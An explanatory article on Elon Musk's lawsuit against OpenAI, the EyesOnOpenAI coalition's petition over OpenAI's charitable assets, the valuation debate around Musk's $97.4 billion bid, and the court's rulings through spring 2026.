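# Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the EyesOnOpenAI coalition's campaign over its charitable assets

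## What were Musk and the EyesOnOpenAI coalition each asking for?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Over the next decade its leaders moved the work into a business that could take investors' money, and by the end of 2024 they were planning to end the charity's control of that business. Elon Musk, who had co-founded the charity and given it tens of millions of dollars, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. In January 2025 a group of California foundations and nonprofits began pressing the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to step in. Labor organizations soon joined the group, which later took the name EyesOnOpenAI. Musk and the coalition both relied on the founding promise that OpenAI's property would serve the public, but they wanted different things done about it.

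### From charity to public benefit corporation

The founders incorporated the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on December 8, 2015, and ran it from San Francisco. In its certificate of incorporation, which the coalition later quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they "irrevocably dedicated" its property to developing artificial intelligence for the public benefit. They also barred any private person from taking a share of its income or assets, and wrote that the nonprofit would seek to open-source its technology, meaning publish it for anyone to use, "when applicable". OpenAI (2024) puts early cash donations at $137 million.

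That was far too little for the computing power the researchers came to want. On March 11, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The mission, in the wording OpenAI has used since, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

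*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) identifies three features that distinguished this design from an ordinary start-up: a nonprofit parent with undisputed control, caps on returns, and a legal duty on managers to put safety ahead of profit. The nonprofit's control was tested in November 2023, when its board fired Altman for lack of candor and he returned four days later after pressure from staff and from Microsoft, the largest investor. Musk and the coalition both cite that week as proof that the nonprofit had only formal control of the company.

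On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published a plan to end nonprofit control. The for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI wanted the change so it could raise money, because investors at this scale wanted conventional stock. The coalition objected that Delaware law lets a PBC's directors weigh the public benefit but gives the public no way to make them do so, since only holders of a substantial block of shares can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

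The plan lasted a little over four months. On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI would still replace the caps with ordinary stock, so the nonprofit would exchange its claim on everything above the caps for shares like any other investor's.

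OpenAI completed this recapitalization on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit then held 26 percent of the shares, plus a warrant (a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years). Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

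Bonta had set his conditions the day before, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU. The main ones concern governance:

- The nonprofit holds special "Class N" shares. Through them its board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission or to sell the company's material assets.
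- On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. They must leave shareholders' financial interests out of account.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board.
- Within a year, at least one other director of the nonprofit must serve on its board alone.
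- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move out of California. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet his office every quarter.

Of Weiss's three features, nonprofit control survived, the caps were removed, and safety kept its priority for one class of decisions. The strength of the surviving control is debatable. Fortune (2026) points out that the nonprofit could sell its whole equity stake and still control the PBC's board, because that control does not depend on the ordinary shares. But the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to keep them. At closing, seven of that board's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board, so all but one of the people who could dismiss the PBC's directors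 were PBC directors themselves.

Bonta agreed not to object to the deal, but he did not explicitly approve it. He relied on information that OpenAI had supplied and reserved all his rights. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, likewise issued a "Statement of No Objection", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### Who can hold a charity to its purpose

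A charitable trust is the legal duty to use property given or held for a charitable purpose only for that purpose, which is stricter than a general duty to do good. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), one of the cases the coalition relied on, a California appeals court held that a corporation that had run a hospital for many years could not spend its assets on medical clinics. The judges did not doubt that clinics were desirable, but the corporation did not hold its assets for that purpose. On that reasoning, a charity set up to develop safe AI cannot fulfill its duty just by making generous grants for health or education, which is part of why the December 2024 plan met such resistance.

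Named beneficiaries of a private trust can sue if the trustee misuses their money, but a charity's beneficiaries are the public at large, so the law has the state attorney general enforce the duty. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the official release in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. California's statute gives its attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and the power to demand documents and sworn testimony. It also covers charities from other states that do business or hold property in California, so OpenAI answered to both offices. The coalition argued that Delaware's law governs internal matters such as bylaws, but that California has the stronger claim over the assets because the nonprofit built them up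 there.

A donor has a much weaker position. Donors no longer own the money they gave and have often taken a tax deduction for it, and Fortune (2024) describes attempts to get a gift back or redirect it as "typically doomed". To have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court, a donor generally needs more than the fact of having given, such as a condition attached to the gift or a right to sue on the charity's behalf. Lawyers disagree about how far such exceptions extend. Musk tried several of them in his successive complaints.

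### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left the nonprofit's board in February 2018 but kept contributing until September 2020. Sources differ on the total he gave. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives $38 million, Fortune's 2024 report gives $44.6 million over five years, and the coalition's petition gives $44 or $45 million. OpenAI says that less than a third of the $137 million came from Musk, which would put his total below about $46 million and is consistent with all of these figures.

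Musk filed his first *Complaint* (2024) in San Francisco Superior Court on February 29, suing Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the nonprofit and seven related companies. He based the case on what he called the "Founding Agreement", under which OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity's benefit and would publish its technology unless safety weighed against it. He said this agreement appeared in the 2015 certificate of incorporation, among other places. He argued that OpenAI had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft by keeping the design of its GPT-4 model secret and licensing its technology to that company. His five claims included breach of contract and breach of fiduciary duty, and he asked the court to compel OpenAI to return to its mission.

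SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk files new lawsuit against OpenAI over for-profit shift* (2024) reported that Musk withdrew the case a few months later without giving a reason. He filed a similar one in federal court on August 5, with fraud and racketeering now leading the list of claims. Fraud is an attractive claim for a donor because he can say that the deception wronged him as well as the charity.

On November 14, the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) expanded the case to 26 counts, adding antitrust claims and making Microsoft and the investor Reid Hoffman defendants. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former member of the nonprofit's board, sued partly "derivatively", or on behalf of the nonprofit itself. A third plaintiff was xAI, Musk's AI company and a competitor of OpenAI. Count 20 was breach of charitable trust. California law made Attorney General Bonta an indispensable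 party to a separate count of self-dealing. Musk's lawyers had asked him to join as a plaintiff, and they named him as a defendant when he did not consent.

Musk's core claim, which changed little throughout, was that Altman and Brockman had won his money, name and recruiting help by promising an open charity, then moved its staff and intellectual property into companies that enriched the two men and Microsoft. He wanted the court to take those gains away and hold OpenAI to its original purpose. He also sought three times his donations and publication of the research behind GPT-4, which Fortune noted in 2024 would have helped xAI. The court never ruled on the claim's merits because a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Fortune, 2026).

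### The coalition's petition

Bonta's office was already asking about OpenAI's charitable assets when the coalition took up the issue. On December 6, 2024, one of his deputies wrote to OpenAI to ask how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what they were worth, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had been writing to the attorneys general since Altman's firing and return. It argued that any business taking control of OpenAI should pay a premium for that control to a charity with no ties to the company.

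The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led the new effort. The foundation, headed by Fred Blackwell, is one of the country's largest community foundations, and LatinoProsperity, headed by Orson Aguilar, works to close the Latino wealth gap. Their first letter to Bonta, dated January 29, had 27 signatures, mostly from the heads of California foundations and civic groups. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025), the signers asked him to investigate and to block the conversion unless OpenAI valued all its charitable assets properly and reserved them for public benefit.

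The April 9 petition, backed by more than 50 organizations, turned this into a legal case. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* records that the Teamsters' California public affairs council, United Domestic Workers and other labor groups had now joined. The petitioners asked Bonta to investigate, using forensic accounting, and then sue OpenAI. They wanted the suit to freeze the restructuring and obtain a full account of everything the nonprofit had received, spent and developed. They also wanted it to secure a fair market valuation that counted the nonprofit's right to direct OpenAI as a separate asset and was at least as high as Musk's $97.4 billion bid. Finally, they wanted the assets to go to new or existing charities with independent boards and no ties to OpenAI's managers or investors.

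None of this required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit," Blackwell told KQED for *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. He wanted the assets accounted for and an independent entity to emerge from the process. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the nonprofit and had no intention of selling it.

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has kept the same two demands through each change in OpenAI's plans: a full independent valuation of the charitable assets, and control of them by people independent of the business. Encode (2025), an AI policy organization, described the coalition as "newly-named" when it announced a joint open letter on August 4, and the group has since grown to more than 60 organizations. By August, OpenAI had already promised to keep the nonprofit in control. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that the coalition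 considered this insufficient because the same people could still serve on the boards of both the nonprofit and the business. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the overlapping boards do "not speak to independent decision-making".

### The health care conversions of the 1990s

Both demands come from an earlier episode in California. In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, transferred most of its managed care business to a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. Under pressure from regulators, Blue Cross agreed to endow two independent foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation and The California Endowment. They were to receive cash and shares worth more than $3 billion, according to the San Francisco Foundation. When Health Net, another large insurer, converted to a for-profit, it set up the California Wellness Foundation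 and endowed it with $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the new company's stock. The heads of The California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation signed both the January letter and the April petition, so the coalition includes two foundations created through the remedy it proposed.

In both the Blue Cross case and OpenAI's, a for-profit subsidiary came first, and the question of what the charity was owed came years later. The charities' purposes are less alike. A health foundation can keep serving patients through grants without any say in how an insurer runs. The OpenAI nonprofit's purpose concerns how AGI turns out, and a foundation with a large endowment but no authority over OpenAI's models would have fewer ways to pursue it. The coalition therefore wanted the valuation to include the right of control, to account for the lost authority, and insisted that whoever received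 the money be able to advance the same purpose.

Musk wanted the original bargain enforced, including the promise of open technology. But the coalition acknowledged serious arguments against open-sourcing AI, and objected mainly that OpenAI had dropped the promise for profit.

| | Musk's lawsuit | The coalition |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | The conversion, and private gain from what the charity built | Any restructuring that goes ahead before a full valuation and safeguards for the assets |
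| Who should hold the assets | The nonprofit, bound to its founding mission (though Musk's 2025 bid would have transferred them to his own group of investors) | One or more charities independent of OpenAI's managers and investors |
| Who should decide | A federal court, on the claim of a donor and co-founder | The attorney general on the public's behalf, through a lawsuit of his own |

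## Did Musk's $97.4 billion bid show what the nonprofit's assets were worth?

Before February 2025, nobody had publicly put a price on what the nonprofit owned. OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit shares in the new PBC in exchange for its existing rights, and had promised that independent financial advisers would value them fairly. Musk's bid priced those rights at $97.4 billion, and two months later the coalition included that figure in its demands. How well the bid reflects their value depends on how firmly the bidders were committed and what the nonprofit was giving up.

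### The terms of the bid

The bid came on February 10, 2025, six days after a hearing on Musk's request for a court order to stop the restructuring. It was a letter of intent, which outlines a deal before the parties negotiate a binding contract. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff (2025), wrote it on behalf of xAI, Baron Capital Group, Valor Management, Atreides Management, Vy Fund III, Emanuel Capital Management, Eight Partners VC and others he did not name. The group proposed to buy "all assets" of OpenAI, Inc. for about $97.375 billion, which it expected to pay entirely in cash. Because the nonprofit controlled the for-profit company, the buyers would have gained control of the business without buying out Microsoft or any other investor.

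The letter did not commit the group to buy. The group first wanted to examine the books of the nonprofit and its for-profit companies, and the results had to satisfy it "in its sole discretion". The final price depended on a contract the two sides had yet to negotiate. Toberoff also wrote that the figure depended on the accuracy of OpenAI's public statements about the nonprofit's "complete control" of its subsidiaries, although Musk was arguing in court that this control was a formality. The proposal would lapse on May 10, or sooner if OpenAI declined it in writing.

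Altman turned the offer down on social media the same day. Mathews's *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI* (2025) reported that OpenAI's lawyers filed the letter in court two days later, which made its terms public. Musk's side also filed that day. AFP's *Musk to pull OpenAI bid if it stays non-profit* (2025) reported that he would withdraw the bid if the board halted the conversion and took the "for sale" sign off the charity's assets. Otherwise, Musk's side argued in the filing, the charity should receive what an arm's-length buyer, meaning one with no ties to the seller, would pay.

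The board formally rejected the bid by unanimous vote on February 14. "OpenAI is not for sale," Taylor said, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer*. In its reply to the bidders, OpenAI complained that the court filing had added "new material conditions" to the proposal.

### Why the bid looked like a floor

A charity that hands valuable property to a business should receive fair value for it. The nonprofit was due to give up its control of the for-profit company and its claim on profits above the caps, and neither right had a market price. The nonprofit had two employees and $22 million in cash and other assets, according to *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025), so a buyer would be paying almost entirely for its legal rights over the business. Altman sat on the nonprofit's board and ran the company that would compensate it, which gave outsiders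 reason to distrust a price the two organizations agreed on.

Musk's group had now offered $97.4 billion for the same assets. If the board accepted shares worth less, it would have to explain to the attorneys general why the charity should take the smaller amount. The day after the bid, Fortune (2025) reported that Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, said that simply making the offer "sets a floor".

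The stake OpenAI reportedly planned for the nonprofit was worth much less than the floor set by Musk's $97.4 billion bid. The newsletter Duo Discover, citing The Information, put the expected stake at 25 percent of a company that a coming funding round would value at $260 billion. That stake would have been worth $65 billion, about two-thirds of the bid.

A count of shares also leaves out the control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to direct a business. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* says this premium is usually 20 to 30 percent of a company's value, and occasionally as much as 70 percent. For a $300 billion company, control alone would be worth between $60 billion and $210 billion. Adding the low end of that range to a 25 percent stake worth $75 billion gives $135 billion, compared with Musk's bid of $97.4 billion.

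This estimate depends heavily on how the premium is applied. If it applies only to the nonprofit's own stake, adding 30 percent to $75 billion gives $97.5 billion, almost exactly the bid. The argument for applying it to the whole company is that the nonprofit controlled all of it, however small its share of the profits. The letter of intent did not divide its price between control and profits, so it does not show which method the bidders had in mind, if either.

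### How the petition used the number

The coalition's April 9 petition described Musk's offer as "setting a floor for the value of the charitable assets". The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners asked that any valuation "equal or exceed $97.4 billion" and include the nonprofit's "existing right to control the direction and operations of OpenAI".

The clause on control probably mattered more than the minimum. According to the petition, the nonprofit was entitled to only 2 percent of profits until Microsoft reached its profit cap, apparently $92 billion, and OpenAI did not expect any profits until 2029. A valuation based only on the nonprofit's expected near-term income might therefore be low. OpenAI's description of the exchange invited that approach. In its court filing of the same day, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit would swap its "current economic interest" for shares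 in the PBC, and mentioned no payment for control.

The petition said the nonprofit's board would have to give the offer due consideration, but the board had rejected it eight weeks earlier, and under the letter's terms a written refusal ended the proposal. The coalition was therefore asking Bonta to adopt the price in a lapsed offer as a legal minimum. A lapsed offer can still be evidence of value, but only if the buyer intended to complete the purchase.

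### Was it a real price?

OpenAI argued that Musk had not meant it. Its filing of April 9 was a counterclaim, a suit by the defendant against the person suing it, and it accused Musk and xAI of a campaign of harassment that included "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets". OpenAI alleged that:

- The letter came with no evidence of financing for a purchase of nearly $100 billion.
- The letter based its price partly on financial "projections", which OpenAI had never published or given to Musk or the other named investors. None of them had examined the business.
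- Ron Baron, whose firm was among the bidders, said on CNBC that he had committed $5 million. He suggested that the purpose was to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.
- The price was a joke, a reference to a character called 974 Praf in a novel by Iain Banks.

OpenAI wanted the court to stop Musk's campaign and hold him responsible for the damage, which it said included the cost of the board's legal and financial analyses of the bid. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on August 12 that Musk had to face the counterclaim, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Her ruling let OpenAI try to prove its allegations, but she did not decide whether they were true. The jury's May 2026 verdict concerned the deadline for Musk's own claims, as OPB reported, so it did not decide whether the bid was a sham.

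Some of the evidence supports both sides. In August OpenAI told the court that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about financing the bid, and that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed the letter of intent, according to Fortune (2025). Looking for such a rich partner suggests that the bid was not purely a stunt, but also that the money was not all in place. Musk's offer to withdraw the bid if OpenAI agreed to remain a charity is ambiguous too. It suggests that owning OpenAI was not his main aim, but it fits a bidder who wanted OpenAI to remain a charity and thought the public should otherwise get full value.

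Musk competes with OpenAI, which makes his price harder to interpret even if he was sincere. xAI stood to gain from owning OpenAI's technology and from disrupting its fundraising, so it might have offered more than the assets were worth to anyone else. It could equally have offered too little, since its investors had not seen OpenAI's accounts and expected to negotiate. The conditions in the letter are ordinary for a purchase of this size, but they mean that the group risked almost nothing by naming a high number.

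The board was also free to refuse the bid. Another Fortune (2025) article explained that a nonprofit board has no duty to take the best price because its duty is to its charter. OpenAI's directors could reasonably conclude that selling control of AGI research to a rival would defeat the charity's purpose at any price. Robert Bartlett, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that they were "on perfectly solid footing to say no to Musk's bid". But if the board transferred the same control to the PBC, it would still have to show that the charity had received enough for it.

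The bid was therefore a good reason to demand an independent valuation, but it was not reliable enough to replace one. In setting its minimum, the petition treated a conditional figure from an interested party as a market-confirmed value.

### What the nonprofit received

Whether $97.4 billion was a high price also depends on the company valuation it is compared with. An October 2024 funding round had valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and by the time of the bid the company was in talks to raise money at up to $300 billion, according to *Unsolicited offer complicates Sam Altman’s plans to convert OpenAI* (Toonkel and Jin, 2025). The bid was 62 percent of the October valuation and 32 percent of the $300 billion figure.

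OpenAI's valuation had reached about $500 billion by its October 2025 recapitalization. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put the nonprofit's assets, mostly its 26 percent stake, at roughly $130 billion.

| Date | Offer or stake | Amount | Company valuation | Share of the company | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Musk's bid | $97.4 billion | $157 billion | 62% | Passes to the buyers |
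| February 2025 | Musk's bid | $97.4 billion | $300 billion | 32% | Passes to the buyers |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's reported plan | $65 billion | $260 billion | 25% | Passes to the PBC |
| September 2025 | OpenAI's announced plan | $100 billion | $500 billion | 20% | Stays with the nonprofit |
| October 2025 | Recapitalization | $130 billion | $500 billion | 26% | Stays with the nonprofit |

The nonprofit received shares worth a third more than Musk's bid and kept the control his group had wanted to buy. It also received the warrant, which is not part of the $130 billion. The warrant requires a tenfold rise in the share price, which would make the company worth over $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Like the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the caps, the warrant is valuable only if OpenAI succeeds on an enormous scale.

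Most of the gain over Musk's figure came from the company's rising value. At a $500 billion valuation, a bid for 32 percent of the company would have been $162 billion. The nonprofit's percentage stake was almost the same in October as in the February reports, so there is little sign in these figures that the bid won it a larger share. The big improvement on the February plan was that the nonprofit kept control, which OpenAI had announced in May.

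Musk's group had also offered cash, whereas the nonprofit's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI. That 26 percent stake would be worth less than the bid if OpenAI's valuation fell below about $375 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in January 2026 that the coalition planned to press the nonprofit to diversify in case AI valuations collapse.

New funding rounds reduce the nonprofit's percentage of the company because they create shares it does not own. Suppose investors value OpenAI at $700 billion and then put in $100 billion. The company is then worth $800 billion, and the nonprofit's share falls from 26 percent to 22.75 percent, which is still worth $182 billion. Multiplying the new valuation by the old 26 percent would overstate the stake at $208 billion.

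The coalition's figures also need care because they cover the whole company, including the interests of Microsoft, employees and other investors. Its petition gives OpenAI's worth as $157 billion in one sentence and $300 billion in the next. The petition does not state outright that all of this is charitable property, but it uses "OpenAI" for both the charity and the business, and goes straight from these valuations to the tax exemptions that helped the nonprofit grow. Reading $300 billion as the value of the charitable assets would wrongly include the investors' shares.

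A broader claim could rest on the petitioners' argument that the staff and technology the nonprofit moved into the business in 2019 were charitable property, and the business grew from them. Putting a dollar value on that claim would require separating the growth due to those assets from the growth that investors' billions paid for. The forensic accounting the coalition requested could be used for this. The coalition has also used a figure of at least $180 billion. At a company valuation of $700 billion or more, the nonprofit's stake alone would be in that range, so the figure does not depend on counting investors' shares.

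### From pricing control to pricing the caps

After OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would keep control, Musk's bid no longer reflected the value of what the nonprofit was giving up. His group had offered to buy everything the nonprofit owned, but under the revised plan the nonprofit was giving up only its claim on profits above the caps. A fair price for that claim could be well above or below $97.4 billion.

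Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent the day after OpenAI announced the $100 billion stake in September 2025, argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the difference between $500 billion and what the company would be worth if the caps stayed in place. If investors would have paid $350 billion for the capped company, for example, the minimum would be $150 billion. Public Citizen suspected that the actual difference was more than $100 billion, because investors had made the end of the caps a condition of new funding and OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion in less than two years.

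The test at least measures the value of what the nonprofit was giving up. But it would give the nonprofit the entire gain from removing the caps, including any part that came from making it easier to raise money, so investors would have little reason to agree to the change. It also depends on the value of a company that no longer exists, which valuers could only estimate.

Public Citizen treated the control premium as a separate payment, due only if the nonprofit gave up control. On that view, the October deal postponed the question Musk's bid had raised about what control was worth. A valuer would have to answer it if the nonprofit's board ever surrendered its Class N shares.

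## What did the court decide about OpenAI's charitable assets?

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers never decided whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets. Between March 2025 and May 2026, she ruled on who could sue over them and whether California's charity law applied, and finally ruled that Musk had sued too late. Several of her rulings would help the attorney general if he brought his own case.

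### The refusal to halt the conversion

In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the restructuring until a trial. To get one, he had to show that he was likely to win. Gonzalez Rogers denied his request on March 4, 2025 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

The judge first considered whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. No contract or gift document set out any terms, so Musk relied on emails. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but too weak for an injunction. Other evidence implied that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit.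 She called his chance of success "a toss-up".

If a trust existed, the judge thought the other considerations favored Musk. She thought that preventing a breach would serve the public and that it would not be unfair to hold Altman and Brockman to their promise not to enrich themselves. She also agreed that "significant and irreparable harm" follows when a nonprofit uses the public's money, given as tax-deductible gifts, to become a for-profit. But she noted that Musk's offer to buy the assets undermined his claim of such harm.

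Because of the public interest, the judge offered an early trial on this claim in the fall of 2025. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, reported that Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at UCLA, considered the ruling "a big win" for Musk. Dorff expected the coming trial to deter OpenAI's directors from completing the conversion, because they might be personally liable if a court later found it illegal. The trial did not start until April 2026, six months after OpenAI completed its recapitalization. Unlike the plan Musk had tried to stop, the recapitalization left the nonprofit in control, and OpenAI (2026) says Musk did not try to block it.

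### The claims that fell away

The judge also dismissed some of Musk's 26 claims. In the March order, she dismissed the self-dealing claim he and Zilis had brought on the nonprofit's behalf. Under California law, the attorney general can bring such a claim. So can a charity's current members, directors and officers, or a person the attorney general authorizes, provided that the attorney general is part of the case. Musk and Zilis had left the nonprofit years before, and Bonta had not authorized them. On May 1, she dismissed their remaining claims on the nonprofit's behalf, again for lack of standing. After that, Musk could still sue over what OpenAI had done to him as a donor, but not to recover property for the charity.

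Other claims failed for reasons unrelated to charity law. The judge dismissed a claim about directors shared with Microsoft because both directors had left OpenAI's board before Musk raised it. In August 2025 she permanently dismissed three more claims, two of them for racketeering, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). The legal research site Midpage lists fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust among the claims she allowed to continue. She left the antitrust claims for a second phase of the case.

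In October, at the judge's direction, Musk chose between two overlapping claims. He dropped the claim that OpenAI had broken an implied contract and kept the claim of unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense.

### The January 2026 decision to hold a trial

On October 17, 2025, OpenAI (2025) moved for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge can grant this only if the two sides have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied the motion on January 15, 2026, in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

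OpenAI mainly argued that a donor has no standing to enforce a charitable trust. The 1959 edition of the standard summary of American trust law supported that view, excluding donors unless they had some special interest in the trust. The 2012 edition says donors can sue, and the judge found that California courts follow the newer version. She also relied on a 2005 case in which a California appeals court let a donor sue UCLA's foundation over a professorship the donor had endowed.

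OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given much of his money through donor-advised funds rather than directly to the nonprofit. In these accounts, the donor takes an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can recommend which charities receive it. The judge replied that excluding everyone who gives this way would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. Her reasoning let large donors sue but did not extend to the general public, so the coalition still needed the attorney general.

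In a third ruling on standing, which matters more to the attorney general, Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that California's charity statute did not apply to it because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. She reasoned that OpenAI had "amassed its charitable assets in California", did most of its work there and had allegedly broken its duties there. The coalition had made much the same argument to Bonta.

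The judge left the jury to decide whether Musk's gifts to OpenAI created a trust. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were general. Musk said he gave on the terms that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source. The judge found enough evidence for a jury to believe either side. She rejected the idea that a donor's purpose must go beyond the charity's own mission. For example, money given to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust even though the hospital already does research.

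The evidence of deception was also strong enough for a trial. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they converted to a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". According to the order, after creating the for-profit company in 2019, OpenAI moved all the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it.

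Microsoft had to go to trial on one claim, that it had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties. In a 2018 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open project so that its leaders could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### Who would have received the money

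The day after that decision, Musk filed a list of the remedies he wanted. OpenAI says the only remedy listed was disgorgement, a court order to hand over gains obtained through wrongdoing. The nonprofit would pay Musk more than $100 billion.

This is OpenAI's description, but OpenAI supports it with quotes from Musk's own side. In March the judge asked whether Musk wanted the same remedy on all four claims, and his lawyer answered, "Correct, Your Honor." His damages expert, Paul Wazzan, testified that if Musk won, some of the nonprofit's economic interests "would transfer to Musk". The earlier rulings help explain this awkward request, because they meant Musk could no longer sue on the charity's behalf and had to seek money for himself.

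According to OpenAI, Wazzan multiplied three numbers:

1. the current value of the for-profit company
2. the nonprofit's share of that company
3. the fraction of the nonprofit's value that came from Musk's contributions

The third number is the most debatable. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake was worth $130 billion, so an award of more than $100 billion would credit Musk with over three-quarters of it. The judge put his donations at about $38 million, which is 28 percent of the $137 million in early cash gifts. The same share of the nonprofit's stake would be $36 billion. To reach $100 billion, Wazzan must have credited Musk with much more than his share of the cash. Musk had also claimed to have contributed his name and help with recruiting, which are far harder to value.

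Press reports differ on the total Musk sought. The Decoder (2026) gives $134 billion, which probably adds Microsoft's gains to OpenAI's, since Wazzan's report covered both. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported only that Musk wanted "hundreds of billions of dollars" from the defendants, including Microsoft. The coalition's figure of at least $180 billion is an estimate of the value of the charity's assets, not of Musk's claim.

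On April 7, three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request. His lawyer Toberoff told The Wall Street Journal that Musk "is not seeking a single dollar for himself". Musk now asked the judge to:

- return all wrongful gains, including Microsoft's, to the nonprofit
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and remove both Altman and Brockman as officers
- order OpenAI to keep its original charter commitments, under the court's continuing supervision
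- undo the October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI called this a "legal ambush". It argued that recovering money for the nonprofit was a derivative claim, which the judge had already ruled Musk could not bring. It also argued that only the attorney general, a director or a sufficient number of members could ask a California court to remove a charity's director. Within OpenAI, Wazzan had calculated only the nonprofit's gains, so there was no estimate of what Altman or Brockman should return. Musk's own expert on nonprofits had testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings, not the 2025 deal.

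These objections were serious, but most concerned Musk's right to make the request and his delay in making it. They would have little force against the attorney general, who can seek money for a charity and the removal of its directors. OpenAI's other main argument, that both attorneys general had approved the recapitalization, was overstated, because Bonta had agreed only not to object.

### The verdict and the deadline

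The judge split the trial into a first phase on liability and a second on remedies. She kept the main financial questions for herself, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. By then the fraud claims were no longer part of the case. Fortune (2026) reported on April 25 that Musk's case now focused on breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and that the jury's verdict would be advisory, leaving the final decision to the judge.

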